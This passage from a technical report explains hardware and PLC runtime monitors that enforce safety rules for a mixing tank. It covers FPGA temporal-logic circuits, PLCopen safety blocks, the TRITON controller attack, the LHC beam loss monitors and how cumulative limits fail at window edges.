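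To compare the four combinations, Tracy and colleagues generated random rules by joining one, three or five common patterns, and compiled them for a large Xilinx FPGA. The choice of design changed how many flip-flops and lookup tables (the small memories that serve as gates in an FPGA) the circuit used by up to a factor of five, and reduced throughput by up to 63%. Symbolic nondeterministic machines performed best across the widest range of cases, but no design was best in every case.

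The number of inputs made a large difference. With 100 input signals and five patterns per rule, the chip could hold 1,000 symbolic monitors but fewer than ten explicit ones. These results leave out the circuits that carry signals on and off the chip, which a real monitor might need.

Speed hardly matters for a tank whose commands arrive seconds apart. Symbolic deterministic machines used the fewest flip-flops, except for small, simple rules, but their logic was deeper and an inspector needs a table to decode their binary state numbers. In a circuit that follows the syntax tree, each stored bit still corresponds to a part of the rule. That readability may justify a few extra flip-flops in a device that outsiders have to check.

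### Rules loaded into a fixed circuit

Each of these circuits is specific to its rule, so changing the rule on an FPGA means rerunning the synthesis software, which turns a circuit description into gates and can take tens of minutes. Somebody then has to check the new circuit. The alternative is a fixed circuit that reads the rule from memory.

Reinbacher and colleagues built a small processor that evaluates a rule's syntax tree one operator at a time. It has 22 instructions of 40 bits each, and takes one clock cycle for an untimed operator and four for a timed "since". On the Cyclone IV, it uses 1,297 logic elements and 1,075,392 bits of memory, and runs at 106 MHz. A version without timed operators uses 294 logic elements and runs at 122 MHz, so the timed operators account for more than three quarters of the logic.

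Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, build their monitor from identical blocks instead of using a processor. They designed it for standard cells, the ready-made gate layouts used in custom chips, so that it could share a chip with the fast processor it watches. Each block performs one of five operations: AND, OR, NOT, IMPLIES, or WIRE, which passes its input through unchanged. It then updates a queue whose cells hold "true", "false" or "maybe".

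The queue needs "maybe" because these rules concern the future. Suppose the rule is that the drain must open one to three steps from now. At every step, the circuit adds a new "maybe" to the queue and moves the older answers one cell along, so cell 3 holds the answer for three steps ago. If the drain opens, any "maybe" in cells 1 to 3 becomes "true". If the drain stays shut, a "maybe" in cell 3 becomes "false" because the drain did not open in time. The answer can leave the queue one step later. Most operators need one block and one queue, but "until" needs three blocks that share a queue, or two if its window begins immediately.

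Programmable switches connect the blocks according to the syntax tree. Different branches of the tree take different times to reach an answer. In one example, the left branch of an "or" takes five steps and the right branch takes six. The compiler keeps the left answer in its queue for one more step, because the "or" block would otherwise combine answers about different moments.

The largest version has 16 blocks and 16 queues, accepts 16 true-or-false inputs and allows time bounds of up to 256 steps. Synthesis software estimated that, on a 32-nanometre process, it would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.13% of a typical processor chip, and run at 1.25 GHz. Nobody has measured these figures on a finished chip. In simulation, a smaller version with four blocks loaded a new rule in 41 clock cycles.

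The design fits a fast processor much better than a mixing tank. At 1.25 GHz, 256 steps last about a fifth of a microsecond. Slowing the clock to one step a second would extend that to 256 seconds, which is still too short for Rule B. It would also lengthen the delay before each verdict. In the simulations, verdicts arrived eight steps late for one small rule and 11 steps late for another, so the sign-off layer would have to hold a command for eight seconds or more before deciding on it.

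Rule A doesn't fit either, at any clock speed. Every verdict depends on a limited number of steps, so the monitor, like a buffer of recent commands, eventually loses the record of the stirrer starting. It could enforce the rule only if a sensor or an external flip-flop supplied "stirrer running" as an input.

Loading rules as data makes verification easier. The circuit stays the same from one plant to the next, so engineers can check it once and reuse the result, and its area and speed don't depend on the rule. A rule's settings are also small. By Hebballi and colleagues' formulas, they come to roughly a thousand bits for the largest version, whereas reconfiguring an FPGA typically means rewriting thousands to hundreds of thousands of lookup tables. Someone could print the settings on one sheet and compare them with an approved copy.

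A monitor that can load new rules needs more state. Rules A and B need ten bits in total, but the processor that Reinbacher and colleagues built would enforce them with more than a million bits of memory. Most of that memory would be idle, but a tester would have to confirm this. The loaded settings also count as state, because they affect every later output. The plant also depends on the compiler that produced those settings and on everyone who can reach the pins that load them, since an intruder who can load a new rule could load one that permits everything.

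An FPGA partly shares this problem, since its configuration is also loaded data. But designs that accept new rules in service deliberately make the rules easy to change, which is useful in a test laboratory but a liability in a sign-off layer. If a plant's rules change only every few years, a circuit built for those rules is the better choice. If one device must serve many plants, its maker could put the settings in read-only memory, so that changing a rule requires replacing a part.

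### What the correctness proofs cover

The original circuit for Rule A can be proved correct one tick at a time. Before the first tick, there has been no start and the flip-flop holds 0, so s is correct. Now suppose s was correct one tick ago. If the stirrer starts now, the formula is true by definition, and the OR gate outputs 1. If it doesn't start now, the formula is true only if it was true one tick ago and there is no stop now, which the AND gate checks. So s is correct at every tick.

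Reinbacher and colleagues give longer proofs of this kind for their timed operators, including a proof that discarding old entries never changes a verdict. The proofs assume registers that can hold any time, but real registers are finite and must be wide enough for the longest expected run. The proofs also cover only the algorithms, so Reinbacher and colleagues tested the finished circuit separately. They fed it random inputs, compared its output with a software version and with a direct evaluation of the logic's definitions, and fixed the bugs they found. They described a formal analysis of the implementation as "still an open issue".

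Hebballi and colleagues prove, for rules with a single operator, that each verdict is correct once its time bound has passed and doesn't change while it waits in the queue. For larger rules, the result also depends on the procedure that lines up the delays between branches, which the paper explains with an example. Their evidence for the generated circuit is simulation against several rules. Tracy and colleagues rely on established theorems for the step from formula to state machine, and their experiments measure the size and speed of the resulting circuits.

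All of these proofs also assume that the synthesis software preserves the design and that the inputs are accurate at every tick. Even accurate readings can miss an event between ticks. If Rule B's monitor samples the heater once a second, a heater that switches on and off again between two samples doesn't reset the counter, and the drain may open too soon even though the circuit matches its formula. One more flip-flop can prevent this by catching any "on" signal and holding it until the next tick.

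## What do safety PLCs already track, and where do they stop?

Many plants already own a safety PLC, which could enforce Rules A and B. It stores flags and timers much like those in the previous section, but updates them with software instead of dedicated gates. The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. This loop is called the scan cycle, and each pass through it is a scan. The PLC stores all its input values at the start of a scan, so if an input changes during the scan, the change has no effect until the next one. The program's variables can keep their values between scans, so a variable can serve as a flip-flop, with each scan as a clock tick.

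Inside a safety PLC, two or three processors usually run the same program and compare results. In a typical two-processor design, any disagreement switches the outputs off. In a two-out-of-three design, the PLC uses the majority result, so the plant can keep running while someone replaces the faulty processor. This protects against a failed chip but not against a mistake in the program, because all the processors will make the same mistake.

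### A restricted language

Languages such as C can express almost any program, which makes programs written in them hard to check. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, call these *full variability languages*. In a *limited variability language*, users mostly combine ready-made functions from a library, often by drawing wires between boxes called function blocks.

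PLCopen's *Safety Software Technical Specification* (2023), from an industry association for PLC programming, defines 22 such blocks for common safety functions. It also defines two levels at which users can write safety programs:

| Feature | Basic Level | Extended Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made safety blocks, timers and counters | Yes | Yes |
| AND and OR | Yes | Yes |
| NOT, latches, comparisons and arithmetic | No | Yes |
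| Loops with a fixed number of passes | No | Yes |
| Loops that run until some condition is met | No | No |
| Arrays (numbered lists of values) | No | No |
| Variables that keep their values through a power cut | No | No |

At the Basic Level, the blocks are already certified or validated, so the user mainly has to check the connections between them. A user who writes a new block at the Extended Level has to put it through the full verification process before using it. Neither level includes open-ended loops, because a loop that never finished would stop the scan.

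### Two-hand control

A two-hand control keeps an operator's hands out of a press by requiring one hand on each of two buttons. In the version known as type III, the operator must press both buttons within 500 milliseconds of each other, and must release both before the press can run again. The PLCopen block does this with the following states, plus two for start-up:

| State | How the block gets there | Press |
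|---|---|---|
| Buttons Released | Both buttons are up | Off |
| Button 1 (or 2) Actuated | The operator presses one button, which starts the timer | Off |
| Buttons Actuated | The other button follows within 500 ms | On |
| Button 1 (or 2) Released | The operator lets go of one button | Off |
| Locked Off | The operator presses that button again without releasing the other | Off |
| Locked On | One button goes up and the other goes down between two scans | Off |
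| Error | The timer runs out, or a button was already down when the block started | Off |

The press runs only in the "Buttons Actuated" state, but both buttons are also down in "Locked Off", so a stateless check can't distinguish the two states.

Suppose an operator tapes down one button to keep a hand free. The block's timer runs out after half a second, and the block stays in an error state until both buttons are up. PLCopen's type II block has no timer, so the operator could run the press for one stroke with the button taped down. The operator's second attempt would end in "Locked Off".

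PLCopen lists 16 states for the type III block because it gives each kind of error its own code. The timer's value matters only in the two states where the block is waiting for the second button. If the PLC scans every 10 milliseconds, the timer can take 50 values in each, so the block has 14 + 2 × 50 = 114 states. These fit in seven bits, and a test bench could easily try every one.

### Muting a light curtain

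A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when something interrupts them. Pallets that have to pass through would also stop the machine, so a muting block switches the protection off for them. In sequential muting, two sensors stand in front of the curtain and two behind it. For a pallet moving forwards, the block goes through these steps:

1. The pallet reaches sensor 1. The curtain still works, so anyone who interrupts the beams stops the machine.
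2. The pallet reaches sensor 2 while still covering sensor 1. The block starts a timer and ignores the curtain.
3. The pallet passes through the curtain. It has to cover sensors 3 and 4 before it leaves sensors 1 and 2.
4. The pallet leaves sensor 3 while still covering sensor 4. The block stops the timer and the curtain works again.

If the sensors switch in the wrong order or the timer reaches its limit, the machine stops until someone clears the fault and presses a reset button. The block has a mirror-image pair of states for pallets moving backwards. It must also store each sensor's previous value, because several steps depend on whether a sensor has just switched.

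PLCopen allows a time limit of up to two hours, which takes 20 bits to count in 10-millisecond steps. The version in PLCnext, Phoenix Contact's control platform, allows up to 600 seconds, which takes 16 bits.

PLCopen lets the muting block's four sensor signals come from the ordinary controller, and leaves the user to judge the risk. A faulty or compromised controller that sent the signals in the right order could switch off the light curtain until the timer ran out, even with no pallet there. If the safety PLC is a sign-off layer meant to protect against the controller, it has to read the sensors directly.

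### Rules A and B on a PLC

In Structured Text, a standard PLC language that PLCopen permits at the Extended Level, the core of Rules A and B takes four lines:

```
StirrerFlag(S := StirrerStart, R1 := StirrerStop);
HeaterOut := HeaterCommand AND StirrerFlag.Q1;
OffTimer(IN := NOT HeaterOut, PT := T#300s);
DrainOut := DrainCommand AND OffTimer.Q;
```

StirrerFlag is an RS latch, a block that stores one bit. A start sets the bit and a stop clears it. If both arrive in the same scan, the stop takes priority, as in the safer of the two circuits for Rule A. The standard library also has an SR latch, in which the start takes priority, so using SR instead of RS would reintroduce the flaw. OffTimer is an on-delay timer, whose output turns on after its input has been on continuously for 300 seconds.

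The order of the lines also matters. Suppose the heater has been off for an hour and the controller requests the heater and the drain in the same scan. The program turns on the heater, which resets the timer, so the drain stays closed. If the last two lines came first, the timer would still be using the heater's state from the previous scan, and the drain would open for one scan with the heater on.

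At the Basic Level, Rule A isn't possible in this form because it needs a latch. Rule B is possible if an electrician fits a contact that closes when the heater is off, because the program then needs only a timer and an AND gate, with no NOT. PLCopen allows an AND gate at this level to combine an ordinary command with a safety signal, because the controller can then keep the drain shut but can't open it alone.

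The type of timer can change the rule. Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, in *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, describe a second type, found in some manufacturers' libraries and older systems, that adds up the time its input has been on and keeps the total when the input turns off. Under Rule B, such a timer could reach 299 seconds, pause while the heater ran for ten minutes, and let the drain open one second after the heater went off.

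Rule C is harder. Without arrays, the exact version would need 3,600 separately named variables for its samples. The version with seven ten-minute totals needs only seven variables, a timer and some arithmetic, so it is possible at the Extended Level. However, all variables return to their starting values after a power cut. This is safe for Rules A and B, which then block the heater and the drain, but Rule C's reagent total returns to zero and leaves out doses already in the tank.

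### What happens between scans

Like the sampled circuit for Rule B, a PLC can miss a signal shorter than its scan. Whether this matters depends on the wiring. Suppose a safety PLC with a 10-millisecond scan misses a 5-millisecond stop signal from the controller to the stirrer. If the signal has to pass through the PLC, it never reaches the stirrer, which keeps running, so Rule A's flag is still correct. If the signal goes straight to the stirrer and the PLC only monitors the wire, the stirrer stops but the flag stays on, so the heater can run in an unstirred tank.

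The PLC also can't determine the order of events that arrive in the same scan. A pallet moving at two metres a second travels two centimetres during a 10-millisecond scan, so it could reach two closely spaced muting sensors within that scan. The muting block treats this as a wrong sequence and stops the machine, which is safe but inconvenient.

Timers are no more precise than the scan. With a 10-millisecond scan, two button presses 495 milliseconds apart will measure as either 490 or 500, depending on when they fall within the scan, so the two-hand block may accept or reject them. PLCopen includes an error code for when the second button press arrives in the same scan as the timer runs out. The scan also delays responses. If an input changes just after the PLC has read it, almost two scans can pass before an output changes.

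### Numbers that don't fit

On some small controllers, a correct rule can also fail because of the controller's arithmetic. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) studies PLC programs on cheap open-hardware boards, many of which use 16-bit integers. A signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, so a larger result wraps round to a different, often negative, number.

One of their examples is a tank alarm that should sound when the tank is 80% full. The level sensor gives readings from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies each reading by 100 before scaling it to a percentage. At a reading of 898, or about 88%, the product should be 89,800. On a 16-bit board it wraps to 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23% and the alarm does not sound. The alarm can never sound on such a board, because the largest possible product, 32,767, scales to only 32%. The same program works on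 a 32-bit board, and a wider variable for the product would fix it on the 16-bit board.

Rule C could fail in the same way. If the flow meter counts hundredths of a millilitre, 600 mL is 60,000 units, but a signed 16-bit total turns negative just above 327 mL. These boards aren't certified safety PLCs, and PLCopen recommends that safety systems detect such overflows.

Dantas and colleagues then checked 123 programs from two public collections, 60 of them for water treatment. When they set their verification tool to use 16-bit arithmetic without limiting the inputs, it reported overflows in 54 programs (44%). These were all false alarms, and they disappeared once the researchers limited each input to the range of the real sensor circuits. One had depended on a sensor reading of −32,764, which the hardware can't produce. The only genuine overflows they found were in programs they had written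 as tests, so the problem seems to be rare, at least in these collections.

### Proofs about programs with memory

The tool that Dantas and colleagues used has more trouble with stored values. It first checks that a program obeys a rule for the first few scans, then tries to prove that if the program has obeyed the rule for several scans in a row, it will also obey it in the next. This second step lets stored variables start with any value, even ones the program could never produce. A counter might start far above its real maximum and appear to break the rule. The tool then can't complete the proof and returns "unknown", even if the program is safe.

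Salari and colleagues had more success with 13 program units from a train's brake control system. They translated each unit into Python, wrote down what it should do with some help from a language model, and used a program called Nagini to prove that the code did it. All 13 passed, in 21.5 to 32.2 seconds each. The six units with latches or timers averaged 26.6 seconds and the other seven averaged 24.2, so memory seems to add little to the time a proof takes.

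The details weaken that conclusion. Salari and colleagues proved only six of the 13 units as the engineers had wired them, and simplified the other seven. Those seven contain 18 of the 19 latches and timers. The largest unit has 58 blocks, six of them with memory, and the proof covers only a summary of its requirements.

Their timer model also stores only whether the timer has expired, and in the printed code, it expires as soon as its input comes on. For Rule B, such a model could show that the drain waits for the timer, but not that the timer runs for 300 seconds. In another printed example, the function under test calls its own specification, so the two always match. The proof tool also couldn't handle results with more than six parts until its developers fixed it.

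State counts also multiply when blocks are connected, so five copies of the two-hand block have about 19 billion joint states. Testing each block separately may not be enough, because a shared variable can make one block's behaviour depend on another's state. PLCopen therefore allows only one part of the program to write to any shared variable, and requires each safety block to run exactly once per scan.

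### When someone can change the program

These checks apply to one version of the program, but a PLC is designed to accept new versions. Garcia, Zonouz and colleagues, in *Detecting PLC Control Corruption via On-Device Runtime Verification*, added a layer of checks to the scan cycle of a Siemens PLC that controlled a simulated laser cutter. The PLC held new settings in a temporary store and checked them against the machine's state before using them. For example, it triggered an emergency stop if someone changed the cutting speed during an automatic cut. Garcia and colleagues concede that an attacker who could open a programming connection could overwrite or skip the check.

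In 2017, intruders used this kind of access against the Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained control of an engineering workstation, a computer that staff used to program the controllers, and used malware now known as TRITON to load their own code into the controllers. The attack came to light after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, reportedly because a check between their redundant processors had failed.

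The shutdown was fortunate, because redundancy is meant to catch hardware failures, and processors that all receive the same malicious code may agree with one another. Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that can block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows them. Experimental controllers such as SymPLe, which runs function blocks on an FPGA, reduce the amount of software an intruder could alter, but they still need protection against an intruder loading a new configuration. A safety PLC used as a sign-off layer needs at least a switch that physically prevents reprogramming and a routine for checking that the switch is locked.

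## How have working hardware monitors kept long histories in little memory?

Rule C of the mixing tank uses one flow meter and one hour-long window. The beam loss monitors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator, total the readings from each of about 4,000 radiation detectors over 12 windows at once. The longest window covers more than two million readings. The monitors do this inside ordinary FPGAs, using only the memory on the chips, and CERN has relied on them since the collider's first run began in 2009.

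### Why one limit is not enough

The LHC steers two beams of protons round a 27-kilometre tunnel with superconducting magnets, which carry very large currents without resistance as long as they stay cold. Some protons always stray from the beam and heat the equipment they hit. If a magnet coil gets too warm, it stops superconducting, which physicists call a quench. According to *The Beam Loss Monitoring System After LHC Long Shutdown 2 at CERN*, by Saccani, Effinger and colleagues, the beams store 320 megajoules, and about 100 millijoules in a cubic centimetre of magnet can be enough to cause a quench. Cooling the magnet again takes 6 to 10 hours, and replacing a destroyed one takes months.

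A sudden burst of lost protons heats the coil before the liquid helium around it can carry the heat away. A slow loss gives the helium time to remove heat, but can still overheat the coil if it lasts long enough. Dehning (2016), in *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC*, reports that the tolerable loss rate is about 10,000 times higher for a short burst than for a steady loss.

No single limit on either the loss rate or the total loss works for both bursts and slow losses. A slow loss lasting 80 seconds is 800,000 times as long as a burst lasting a tenth of a millisecond, so even at a ten-thousandth of the burst's rate, it adds up to 80 times as many protons. A limit on the total that is low enough for bursts would stop the collider during harmless slow losses, while one high enough to allow those losses would also allow bursts 80 times too large.

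The monitor therefore needs a separate limit for each duration. *The Real-Time Data Analysis and Decision System for Particle Flux Detection* (Zamantzas, 2006), a doctoral thesis, approximated the magnets' tolerance curve with as few steps as the specification allowed, which required 12 windows. The shortest window is 40 microseconds, a little under half the time a proton takes to go round the ring. The longest is 84 seconds, because the tolerable rate stops falling at about 80 seconds.

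The detectors, gas-filled tubes on the outside of the magnets, produce a current when particles pass through them. Electronics in the tunnel convert this current into a number every 40 microseconds and send it through as much as two kilometres of optical fibre to a card on the surface, away from the radiation. Each card has one FPGA, which handles 16 detectors and so maintains 192 totals. If any total exceeds its limit, the card withdraws its permission for the beam, and other equipment steers the protons out of the ring. The permission also lapses if the power fails. This monitor measures the effects of commands and can only stop the beam, whereas the tank's sign-off layer checks the commands themselves.

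### Successive running sums

Recalculating the sum of the longest window from scratch would take about two million additions every 40 microseconds. A running sum needs one addition and one subtraction. Suppose a window holds the readings 3, 1, 4 and 1, which total 9. When a 5 arrives, the circuit adds it, subtracts the oldest reading, 3, and gets 11. The amount of arithmetic is the same for a window of any length, but the circuit must store every reading in the window, as in the exact version of Rule C. A shift register for the longest window would need 2,097,152 places for each detector.

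In a 2006 paper, Zamantzas, Dehning and colleagues, in *An FPGA Based Implementation for Real-Time Processing*, avoided this by chaining several short registers. The circuit stores individual readings only briefly. Each time a short running sum consists entirely of new readings, the circuit copies it into the next register as a single value. That register has its own running sum, which can feed another register in the same way. Five registers are enough:

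| Register | Each value is the sum of | A new value arrives every | Values stored | Windows produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 reading | 40 µs | 16 | 0.32 ms and 0.64 ms |
| 2 | 2 readings | 80 µs | 128 | 2.56 ms and 10.2 ms |
| 3 | 64 readings | 2.56 ms | 256 | 81.9 ms and 655 ms |
| 4 | 2,048 readings | 81.9 ms | 64 | 1.31 s and 5.24 s |
| 5 | 16,384 readings | 655 ms | 128 | 21.0 s and 83.9 s |

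The other two windows are simply the latest reading and the sum of the latest two. Each register produces two windows because the circuit can also read a value partway along it. In the second register, the newest 32 values cover 64 readings and all 128 cover 256. The five registers store 592 values for each detector instead of 2.1 million. (The paper's text describes registers of 64 or 128 values each, but the windows in its table require lengths from 16 to 256.)

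Zamantzas and colleagues report that the method needs less than 100 KB for 16 detectors, compared with about 150 MB for plain running sums. The larger figure is based on three million values per detector, roughly what 12 separate registers would hold, one for each window. A single long register read at 12 points would need only 2.1 million values, or 84 MB for 16 detectors at 20 bits per value. The reported comparison therefore overstates the saving a little, but even compared with the single register, the method reduces memory by a factor of more than 800.

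Most of the 100 KB is unused. An earlier version in the thesis stored about 157,000 bits (20 KB) for 16 detectors, but it occupied memory blocks that could hold about 104 KB, because an FPGA's memory comes in blocks of fixed size. With separate blocks for each detector, the design needed 176 blocks of one type, and the smaller of two candidate chips had only 171. Zamantzas made the design fit by storing the data from four detectors side by side, which reduced it to 164 blocks.

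### How late the long sums are

Saving memory this way makes the long sums slightly out of date. The fifth register receives a new value only every 16,384 readings, so the 21-second and 84-second sums change only every 0.66 seconds.

The 2006 paper's table gives the interval both as 655.36 milliseconds and as 32,768 steps of 40 microseconds, which would be 1.31 seconds. A later table from CERN gives 16,384 steps and 655.36 milliseconds. The design confirms the shorter interval, because a circuit that copied a sum of 16,384 readings only once every 32,768 steps would miss half the data.

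The wrong number probably came from an older design. *The LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System's Real-Time Data Analysis Card* (Zamantzas, Dehning and colleagues, 2005) described a fifth register that took in sums of 32,768 readings and refreshed every 1.31 seconds. The thesis describes the same arrangement. Critical Systems Labs' *Review of the CERN LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System* (2011) still gives about 1.3 seconds and lists the thesis among its main sources.

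The 84-second window's delay of 0.66 seconds is less than 1% of its length. The 1.31-second window has the longest delay relative to its length, at one sixteenth. A long total leaves out the newest losses until its next refresh, which makes the monitor slightly lenient. The tank's seven ten-minute totals avoid this by including the block in progress. At the LHC, the shorter windows limit how much a longer one can miss. Any losses missing from the 84-second total arrived within the last 0.66 seconds, and the 655-millisecond window has its own limit and refreshes every 2.56 milliseconds.

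Zamantzas also tested a second-order filter, which estimates recent losses without storing the whole window. In his simulations, its error exceeded the permitted 20% more than once and took a long time to shrink. The successive sums followed an ideal moving window with a delay of 16 readings.

### Choosing the limits

The right limit also depends on the beam's energy. Protons enter the LHC at 0.45 TeV, and the machine was designed to accelerate them to 7 TeV. At full energy, each proton releases more heat and the magnets have less margin, so the tolerable loss is hundreds of times smaller.

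Each card receives the beam energy from another system, which calculates it from the current in the bending magnets. The energy reading has 65,536 possible values, so a complete table for every detector and window would contain more than three billion limits. Zamantzas reduced the energy scale to 32 levels and gave each card only the limits for its own detectors. With 16 detectors, 12 windows and 32 energy levels, each card stores 6,144 limits in 32 KB. If a card fails to load its limits when it starts, it uses built-in minimum values, so the failure would probably cause an unnecessary beam dump rather than prevent a necessary one.

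The card also stores whether each detector is connected and whether operators may mask it, that is, temporarily ignore its requests to dump the beam. Operators can mask a detector only when the beam is too weak to damage equipment, and they can never mask detectors in the most critical places, such as beside the collimators, the blocks that catch stray protons. CERN later added an option to mask a few detectors while new beam enters the ring, but Saccani and colleagues report that operators never used it in normal running.

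### Testing a monitor with 157,000 bits of history

Successive sums save a great deal of memory, but the thesis version still uses 157,000 bits, far too many for an engineer to test every state. Hajdu, Dehning and colleagues, in *Reliability Tests of the LHC Beam Loss Monitoring FPGA Firmware*, call it impractical to try every sequence of inputs. Instead, they loaded special tables that made each of a card's 6,144 limits trigger a beam dump in turn, which took about 12 hours per card. This test shows that every comparison can stop the beam, but not that the sums are correct after every possible history.

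They also wrote tests from the specification without looking at the circuit's design. These tests found violations, and the team rewrote a considerable part of the affected block. For other tests, they built a card that imitates the tunnel electronics, so they could replay recorded losses or send deliberately corrupted data. By 2011, CERN was running each new firmware release on a complete test system at the LHC before using it (Holzer, 2011).

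Other tests check for faults that develop in service. Dehning describes a counter that requires a set of tests every 24 hours. If the tests are overdue, the counter blocks the next beam but doesn't interrupt one that is already circulating. During the tests, the system checks that every card can withdraw its permission, and varies the detectors' high voltage slightly to confirm that each detector is still connected. Another daily check compares the settings in the FPGAs with a reference database. *Self Testing Functionality of the LHC BLM System*, by Emery, Dehning and colleagues, says the aim is for the system to be "as good as new" after each test.

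Some of these safeguards were missing at first. CERN's *The LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System* (2008), an audit from shortly before the LHC first ran, found the procedures incomplete and the protection against tampering and human error inadequate. It also encouraged the team to analyse the FPGA code again once it was final. CERN now requires two people to sign any change to the settings electronically.

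In 2010, CERN asked Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian firm that reviews safety-critical systems, to examine the design. The firm found no reason to think the monitor would miss a dangerous loss, as long as the limits were right, the regular tests continued and the energy reading could be trusted. Its one reservation was that each FPGA had only one copy of the circuits for the running sums and comparisons, partly because the chip had no room for a second.

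A second copy is particularly useful for a running sum. If a fault flips one bit in the stored total, the error stays through every later addition and subtraction until something resets it, whereas a circuit that added up the whole window afresh each time would not carry the error forward. Two copies of the running sum would differ as soon as one of them went wrong.

The review also shows how hard such a device is for outsiders to check. Critical Systems Labs had the circuit's source code and spent four days with its designers, but the reviewers still struggled because the code had few useful comments and there was no complete specification to compare it with. Reading the code took so long that they had no time for their planned review of the software that manages the limits.

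### The operating record and the next version

The most frequent surprise in operation was dust falling into the beam, which caused losses lasting about a millisecond. The monitor dumped the beam 35 times for this reason in the first run, from 2009 to 2013. CERN then moved 816 detectors and adjusted their limits, but the collision energy also rose from 8 to 13 TeV, and the second run had 139 such dumps. Saccani and colleagues report that the system protected the machine throughout both runs.

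Engineers measured the monitor's speed in 2022 by closing collimators to deliberately create losses. The dump request followed within 30 to 177 microseconds. The limit is 267 microseconds, the time a proton takes to make three turns. The two slowest results came from detectors with added filters that stretch the signal. Active protection of this kind is impossible against ultra-fast losses, which happen within a single turn, according to *Status and Strategy for BLM Ionisation Chamber production* by CERN's Gerhard Schneider (2024).

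Between 2018 and 2022, CERN rewrote the firmware in a simpler, more modular form and simulated it until the tests had exercised all of the code. After nearly a year of beam tests and operation, Saccani and colleagues reported that false dumps had disappeared, though they thought it was too early to measure the improvement. The limits still need adjusting as the machine's use changes. *BLM signal thresholds for ion operation during the LHC Run 3* (Morales Vigo, 2025) describes the adjustments for lead-ion collisions.

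CERN plans to replace the surface cards during the LHC's third long shutdown. *Consolidation of the state control and surveillance system* (Boucly, 2025) dates the shutdown to 2026–2029, while *Upgrade of the LHC vacuum control system* (Pigny) gives 2030 as its end. Zamantzas (2024) presents a plan that includes making 400 new processing boards and revalidating the whole system. Saccani and colleagues expect the larger FPGAs to have room for duplicates of critical circuits, which could address the reviewers' reservation from 2011.

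New tunnel electronics may follow in the fourth long shutdown and would take a reading every 5 microseconds instead of every 40. The 84-second window would then cover almost 17 million readings, and a plain shift register would have to be eight times as long. With successive sums, the circuit could add up each group of eight new readings and pass the total to the existing registers, so it would need to store only a few more values.

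## How can cumulative limits be exceeded at window edges and resets?

The LHC's beam loss monitors save memory by adding up readings in blocks. The mixing tank's monitor can do the same for Rule C, which allows at most 600 mL of reagent in any 60 minutes. But its designer has to choose carefully where the blocks end, because once a total resets to zero or an old block drops out, the monitor no longer counts reagent that may still be in the tank.

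The pump always stays within Rule C at its normal rate of 10 mL a minute, so the rule matters only if something makes the pump run faster. Suppose its full speed is 150 mL a minute, which delivers the whole allowance in four minutes.

### Four ways to count an hour

| Design | How long a dose counts | Most reagent in any 60 minutes | Most in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total that returns to zero every hour | 0 to 60 minutes | 1,200 mL | 600 mL an hour |
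| Six ten-minute totals | 50 to 60 minutes | 1,200 mL | 600 mL an hour |
| Seven ten-minute totals | 60 to 70 minutes | 600 mL | 514 mL an hour |
| Token bucket | Until the bucket refills | 600 mL | 400 mL an hour |

If the monitor keeps only a single hourly total, the controller can run the pump at full speed from 10:56 to 11:04, because the total resets at 11:00. The tank receives 1,200 mL in eight minutes, yet neither clock hour contains more than 600 mL. Such a burst overheats a tank, even though the error over a whole day is small, at most 15,000 mL where Rule C allows 14,400 mL.

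Web programmers face the same problem with rate limiters, which cap how many requests a user may send to a website. According to antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a fixed window can let through up to twice the limit, and Scrimba's *Fixed Window Counters* reports a test in which 200 requests passed a limit of 100. Scrimba adds that an attacker can easily work out the window's length by watching when the limit resets. It considers a fixed window defensible if the service can survive twice its limit. Meeting that condition for the tank would mean setting the hourly limit at 300 mL, which halves what the plant can make.

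Six ten-minute totals have the same worst case. Suppose the pump delivers 600 mL between 10:06 and 10:10. At 11:00 the monitor starts a new block and drops the one that began at 10:00, so the pump can deliver another 600 mL by 11:04. Both doses fall within the hour that began at 10:06, about 50 minutes apart. The gap helps in a warm tank, where the first dose has long since reacted, but not in a cold one.

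The fault is that six blocks cover a full hour only at the moment the newest one ends. In general, k blocks of w minutes always cover at least (k − 1) × w minutes, which is why the designer's earlier version had seven. The seventh total keeps the 10:06 dose on record until 11:10, whereas the exact rule would begin to allow more at 11:06. This delay can reach ten minutes. Shorter blocks reduce it but require more totals, and one-minute blocks would need 61.

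Another design keeps only two hourly totals and assumes that the previous hour's reagent went in evenly. At 11:15 it would count three quarters of the total for 10:00 to 11:00, plus everything since. Upstash, a database company that offers this method for web traffic, warns that it is only an approximation because of this assumption. In Scrimba's test it let through 101 requests against a limit of 100, but those requests came in a burst straight across the boundary. A controller that waits until the earlier total counts for less can exceed the limit by much more. If 600 mL goes in just before 11:00, the formula counts only 40 mL of it by 11:56 and will have allowed another 560 mL, so 1,160 mL can enter within an hour.

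### Token buckets

A token bucket stores an allowance instead of a record of doses. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, part of a university textbook on networks, defines it by a fill rate r and a capacity, here called B. A packet of data may pass only if the bucket holds at least as many tokens as the packet's size, and passing removes that many. With millilitres in place of packets, the most that can enter the tank in a time T is whatever the bucket held at the start plus whatever flowed into it:

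amount in time T ≤ B + r × T

A 200 mL bucket that refills at 400 mL an hour therefore passes at most 600 mL in any hour. This limit holds whenever the hour begins, because the bucket doesn't divide time into blocks with edges. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standard, describes data flows in the same way so that routers can work out in advance how to handle them. An easy mistake is to set both the capacity and the hourly refill to the rule's 600 mL, which allows 1,200 mL in an hour.

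The bucket lowers the rate that the pump can sustain. Normal pumping at 10 mL a minute empties a full bucket in an hour, after which the pump can average only 6.7 mL a minute. However, the bucket limits short bursts more tightly than Rule C does. It allows at most 267 mL in ten minutes, which is within the 300 mL that the cooling can handle in a warm tank, whereas the exact rule would allow 600 mL.

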